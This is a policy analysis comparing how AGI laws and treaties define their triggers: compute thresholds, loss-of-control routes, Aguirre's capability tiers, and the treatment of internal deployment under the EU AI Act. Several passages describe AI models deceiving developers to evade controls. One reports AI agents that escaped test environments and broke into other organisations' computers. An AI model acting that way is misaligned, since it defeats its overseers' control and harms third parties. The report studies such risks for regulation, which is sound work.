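*What could a policy banning AGI look like?* (tsvibt, 2024) asks whether a vague definition of AGI would be a problem, given that courts apply vague terms every day. Hernandez replied that society can survive a court confusing murder with manslaughter, but might not survive a similar mistake about AGI. Murderers face prison, whereas companies would probably face fines. Multinationals already arrange their taxes to stay just inside the law, and Hernandez expects their lawyers to treat an AGI ban the same way. A ban that companies could avoid 80% of the time would be nearly useless.

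A commenter who works in Tokyo offered Japan's tax authority as a counterexample. The authority deliberately keeps some limits vague and decides for itself when a company has violated the spirit of the law. It also publishes answers to companies' questions, but these don't bind it if a company exploits a loophole in bad faith. Companies that don't know exactly where the limits are have good reason to stay well within them.

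Hernandez worried that companies would move their most dangerous projects to countries with looser rules. Another difficulty is that an AI regulator with a vague rule and no access to the laboratory would have nothing to judge. Tax officials, by contrast, can demand a company's accounts and see what it did before deciding whether it went too far.

Precise rules can also fail to achieve their purpose. The US ban on assault weapons listed specific models and features, including magazines holding more than ten rounds. According to another commenter, much of the list concerned how military a gun looked, and the ban left more powerful hunting rifles legal. The commenter preferred a list of forbidden AI activities, with a catch-all clause for any method of building superintelligence that nobody had thought of yet.

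Lawmakers could also reverse the definition and treat every system as AGI unless its developer can show that it cannot be dangerous. A critic compared this to classing anything as a nuclear weapon unless it verifiably contains no nuclear material, which would cover a glass of tap water. The reply was that simple exclusions can remove most of the absurd cases. For example, nothing built to a 1925 design or made of paper is a nuclear weapon. Such exclusions work well for spellcheckers and chess programs, but they wouldn't help with the disputed models near the threshold.

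One reader objected that most proposed bans already use compute or chip counts, and Hernandez conceded that the original claim was probably too broad. Another reader recommended starting with a broad definition and narrowing it as knowledge improves, since waiting for a better one leaves less time to apply it. This approach is sensible for a reporting requirement but harder to defend for a rule that shuts down research, because the businesses it closes may not reopen when the definition improves.

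### What the law uses now

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk*. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can add models below this threshold because of their abilities or reach. A developer must notify the Commission once it knows that a model will exceed the threshold, which can be before training ends.

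The compute threshold measures an input, but the danger it is meant to catch is much broader. Under the definition Hernandez quoted, a risk is systemic if a model's unusual abilities could foreseeably harm people's health, safety or basic rights, or society in general, and the harm could spread widely. Nobody could apply that definition to a model quickly, so the Act needs the compute threshold.

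A voluntary Code of Practice describes how developers can meet these duties. It requires them always to consider four risks, including people losing the ability to direct or shut down a model. It also lists the ability to automate AI research as a feature that can make a model dangerous. Both provisions describe routes to harm. Hernandez heard from people involved in drafting the code that the AI companies' feedback repeatedly weakened it. This account is second-hand, but it illustrates a drawback of asking companies to sign the rules that will bind them.

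California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure, and adds duties for those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must assess *catastrophic risk*, meaning the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The incident must follow one of three routes: the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control.

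This definition includes an outcome but avoids Hernandez's trap, because the duty is to assess a foreseeable risk and applies before anyone has died. Developers must also report some warning signs, including a model deceiving them to get around their controls outside a test, if the deception shows that catastrophe has become materially more likely.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and revised to follow California's law closely, uses the same compute figure. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California normally allows 15 days.

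| Rule | Input threshold | Route to harm |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations in training | None in the presumption itself |
| EU Code of Practice | Takes its scope from the Act | Loss of control; automated AI research as a source of risk |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Evading control; unsupervised crime; help with weapons |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for large developers | Close to California's |

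In all of these laws, coverage depends mainly on compute, and the route determines what covered developers have to look for. California's list of routes leaves out AI that speeds up AI research, so a company whose models had doubled the pace of its AI research would have to report this only if it saw a connection to one of the listed harms. The law does make large developers publish and follow their own safety frameworks, which gives thresholds like Anthropic's some legal force, although each company writes its own threshold and can change it.

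The revenue condition leaves another gap. A laboratory with rich investors and no customers would escape the heavier duties, however strong its models were.

### A treaty that presumes the aim

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would probably kill everyone.

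Their definition of superintelligence is the kind that Hernandez criticised, an AI so capable that "it could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". But the next clause removes the need to prove that someone is trying to build one. If anyone develops AI beyond the treaty's training limits without permission, the coalition will assume that they are aiming for superintelligence. Although the treaty exists to prevent that destructive outcome, inspectors would only have to show that a training run exceeded the compute limits to establish a violation.

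| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Prohibited |

These limits are far stricter than any current law. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the maximum. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. They would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

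To prevent secret training, the treaty would also require any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s can do about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At half that speed, which is realistic for training, reaching the prohibited level would take

$$\frac{10^{24}}{0.8 \times 10^{16}} \approx 1.25 \times 10^{8} \text{ seconds}$$

or about four years. A run large enough to need approval would take only about two weeks, so inspectors could easily miss one. The chip limit mainly protects the upper threshold.

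Better algorithms would soon make these thresholds too high. If they cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model as good as DeepSeek-R1 would fit under the prohibited level after about 15 months. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to restrict research on more efficient training and limit runs in the middle band to approved techniques. If waiting would be a security risk, the head of the treaty's technical body could lower a threshold immediately for 30 days, after which the change would need both governments' approval. This is much faster than passing a new law, and it addresses the problem that made the old export controls on computers ineffective.

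Scher and colleagues realise that restricting research is the most objectionable part of their treaty. Perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the work, and ideas are much easier to hide than data centres. The treaty would also delay useful AI and give governments powers they could abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of extinction intolerable. Someone who thinks the chance is far lower, or that a pause wouldn't make AI much safer, has little reason to accept them. The political will for such a treaty didn't exist when they wrote it.

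### Three properties together

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) bases the trigger on a combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence. A model is strong in autonomy if it can carry out long tasks in the real world without much human oversight, in generality if it can do and learn many things it wasn't trained for, and in intelligence if it matches human experts at what it does best. GPT-4 was strong only in generality, while AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is strong only in intelligence.

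| Tier | Trigger | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on the risk and use |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety plan | Guarantees that include control and a permanent off switch |
| 4 | Over 10²⁷ operations in training, or 10²⁰ a second in use | Prohibited | Prohibited |

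A *safety case* is a developer's documented argument that a system is safe enough. Aguirre would also make developers of systems strong in all three properties liable for any harm, even without proof of fault. Other developers could avoid this liability by showing that their system lacks one of the properties. This would give companies a financial reason to build tools that are narrow or act only when instructed.

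The top tier depends on compute because Aguirre considers compute "a proxy for capability, which is then a proxy for risk". Aguirre would count it unusually strictly. If a company trains a small model on a large model's output, the compute used to train the large model counts towards the small model's total. This closes a loophole, but only if developers keep honest records of where their training data came from.

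Tier 3 begins well before full AGI, which Aguirre defines in *What are AGI and superintelligence?* as AI that does essentially all mental work at least as well as top experts, something no person can do. Tier 3 requires only expert-level work across a broad range of tasks, along with the other two properties, so it could give earlier warning.

The Future of Life Institute recommends tiers based on the same properties and compares them to the five-level US classification of drugs. AIGI (2025), an Oxford University research group, suggested sorting systems by the harm they are expected to cause instead. This would be closer to what people care about but would require estimating each system's expected harm, which experts disagree about enormously.

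Aguirre's scheme puts both of the invented systems from the beginning of the report in tier 2. System A, the excellent all-rounder that waits for instructions, is strong in generality and intelligence. System B, which runs its own research but is poor at office work, is strong in autonomy and, within its field, intelligence. This is better than a score threshold, which would miss B, but B would only need to be registered before training. The stricter requirements apply before deployment, and B's owner might never sell it.

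### Naming recursion in a treaty

Negotiators could instead ban the link in the causal route that they fear most. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* proposes that China agree to ban recursive self-improvement in return for equal access to the world's supply of AI chips. It acknowledges that many Americans would resist, since China could catch up or take the lead.

A treaty banning recursion would need a definition that both countries could check. The loosest definition in use would outlaw routine coding help, and a company could get around the strictest by keeping a few people involved. Such a treaty would require work like the Institute for Security and Technology's attempt to separate routine development from true recursion. Even with good wording, each country would need to see how the other's laboratories divide research between people and AI, which is much harder to inspect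 than a building full of chips.

### Before release

Suppose a company finishes training a model in January, uses it to design the next one, and releases the first model in July. Under a rule that applies at release, the regulator would get involved only after the company had spent six months using the model to improve AI. If the company never released the model, the rule would never apply.

Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) defines *internal deployment* as making a model available only within the company that developed it, and describes autonomous AI research as one of its most consequential uses. Apollo Research considers it an open question whether the Act covers such models. Some other laws expressly mention internal use. California's, for example, requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks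 they have found in using their own models.

The uncertainty comes from two exemptions. One covers AI that a company develops and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The other covers research, testing and development of AI systems "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) considers the first exemption narrow and argues that using an AI system inside a company can count as putting it into service.

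On that reading, the Act would probably cover an internal model that also writes code for the company's products, because research isn't its only purpose. The exemption would more plausibly apply to a model that did nothing except run AI experiments. The more completely a company devoted a model to the second link of the route, the weaker the case for applying the Act might be. Lawmakers presumably wanted to protect university laboratories and ordinary experiments, and may not have considered that the research itself could be the danger.

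*The EU AI Act Newsletter #101* summarises a broader reading, in which the Act addresses risks from hacking abilities throughout a model's life, including its initial training, if the developer plans to deploy it in the EU. This reading fits the law's purpose better, but it still depends on the developer's plans, which can change and which outsiders can't observe.

The Commission may soon have to take a position. After AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped test environments and broke into other organisations, its AI Office asked both companies for information. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the cases as the first test of the Act. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the companies had already supplied documents voluntarily but that the office found them insufficient. Some lawyers argue that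 the research exemption places testing outside the Act.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was preparing formal investigations by early December. People familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

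The lawyers' objection is serious, because the second exemption describes testing before release. But a test that breaks into another organisation's computers is more than a test, and it would be odd for a law about dangerous AI to cover a model's customers but not the people it harmed before release. A clearer rule would exempt research based on its size and risk, regardless of its purpose.

Stanciuc reports that fines can reach 3% of yearly sales, so a company that gains more than this by breaking the rules still profits if it is caught. The Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model from the market, but this does little to deter a company that never put its model on the market.

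### How the triggers compare

| Trigger | Clarity | Evidence a regulator could get | How a developer could game it | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI that could cause extinction | Low | Nothing conclusive in time | Deny the ability | Little or none |
| Training compute | High | Records of chips, power and cloud use | Split the work up or use better algorithms | Before training |
| Evading human control | Medium | Incident logs, mostly held by the developer | Avoid looking, or call it a test | Short, often after a first incident |
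| Aguirre's three properties | Medium | Tests and demonstrations | Make one property look weak | Before deployment, or before training in the higher tiers |
| Research at twice the old pace | Low | Internal company data | Choose a favourable baseline | Perhaps months |

Lawmakers keep choosing compute because it does best in three of the four columns, though it is a poor measure of danger. California's condition on evading control is much closer to what people fear, but it gives developers a reason to monitor poorly, since a careless developer would have fewer incidents to report than a careful one. Lawmakers could reduce this incentive by requiring monitoring and treating missing logs as a violation.

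A developer could game Aguirre's properties fairly easily in some ways, such as by adding a confirmation button and claiming that the model depends on people. But the definition also covers systems that somebody could *easily make* autonomous, so a regulator could remove the button and test again.

### An input threshold followed by an inquiry

A law could use a compute threshold to decide which developers to examine, and a route definition to decide what to require of them. A developer above the threshold would have to register and open its records. Investigators would then ask how often people overrule the AI's choice of research questions, how much faster research has become, what the AI may do without approval, and whether it has ever got past its controls. The answers would determine whether the developer needed stronger security, outside supervision or a pause.

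The main advantage is cost. Imagine that developers train 1,000 sizeable models a year, ten of them dangerous, and that a thorough inquiry costs $2 million. Examining every model would cost $2 billion. If a compute threshold selects 40 models, including nine of the dangerous ones, the inquiries cost $80 million. If investigators recognise a dangerous model 80% of the time, the share they catch is

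$$0.9 \times 0.8 = 72\%$$

compared with 80% if they examined everything. The threshold saves 96% of the money and misses less than one additional dangerous model a year.

The weakness of this arrangement, as the invented figures also show, is that officials don't examine dangerous models that fall below the threshold. If better algorithms meant that only half of the dangerous models crossed it, the share caught would fall to 40%. Officials could lower the threshold each year, but they would then have to examine more harmless models. They should also open inquiries for other reasons, such as a serious incident, a credible whistleblower or a company's own report that AI has made its research much faster.

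Counting compute by training run is a mistake for this purpose, because a company may use most of its research compute for experiments, as OpenAI probably did in 2024. It could pursue recursion through thousands of small experiments without any of them exceeding the threshold. A second threshold, based on all the compute a company uses for AI research, would cover these experiments, and officials could partly check the company's total against its purchases of chips and electricity.

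Hernandez's distrust of vague rules applies to the inquiry, since companies could argue for months about whether an AI "really" chooses its own questions. Lawmakers can keep this vagueness out of the first stage, because whether a company registered, kept its logs and let investigators in are matters of fact. Each failure could carry its own penalty. Scher and colleagues' treaty takes this approach to runs in its middle band, where refusing inspectors access to data is enough reason to deny permission. Inspectors can also pause these runs if they see worrying abilities.

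Speed is a harder objection. METR's study of Anthropic took eleven weeks with the company's cooperation. In the European case, about five months passed between OpenAI's disclosure in July and when formal investigations seemed close. If AI is improving at twice its earlier pace, five months now bring as much progress as ten months used to. An inquiry would have to begin during training and continue while the company used the model, because starting a new inquiry after each incident would always leave it out of date.

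Investigators would also collect some of the industry's most valuable secrets, and a leak could help other developers go faster. Inspecting records on the company's premises reduces this risk. Another problem is the shortage of people who understand the work well enough to inspect it, many of whom the same companies want to hire.

Scher and colleagues have a more basic reason to prefer a hard limit. They want to stop development before anyone trains a dangerous model, because once one exists, governments have to control every computer that could run it. Even if an inquiry correctly finds that a model is dangerous, the model may already have been copied or stolen. Whether to accept that risk depends on how likely the first dangerous model is to cause irreversible harm. If it is very likely, a low cap on training is justified despite its enormous drawbacks. If early dangerous models are more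 likely to cause containable damage, relying on an inquiry adds much less risk, provided investigators can order a company to stop both selling a model and using it internally.
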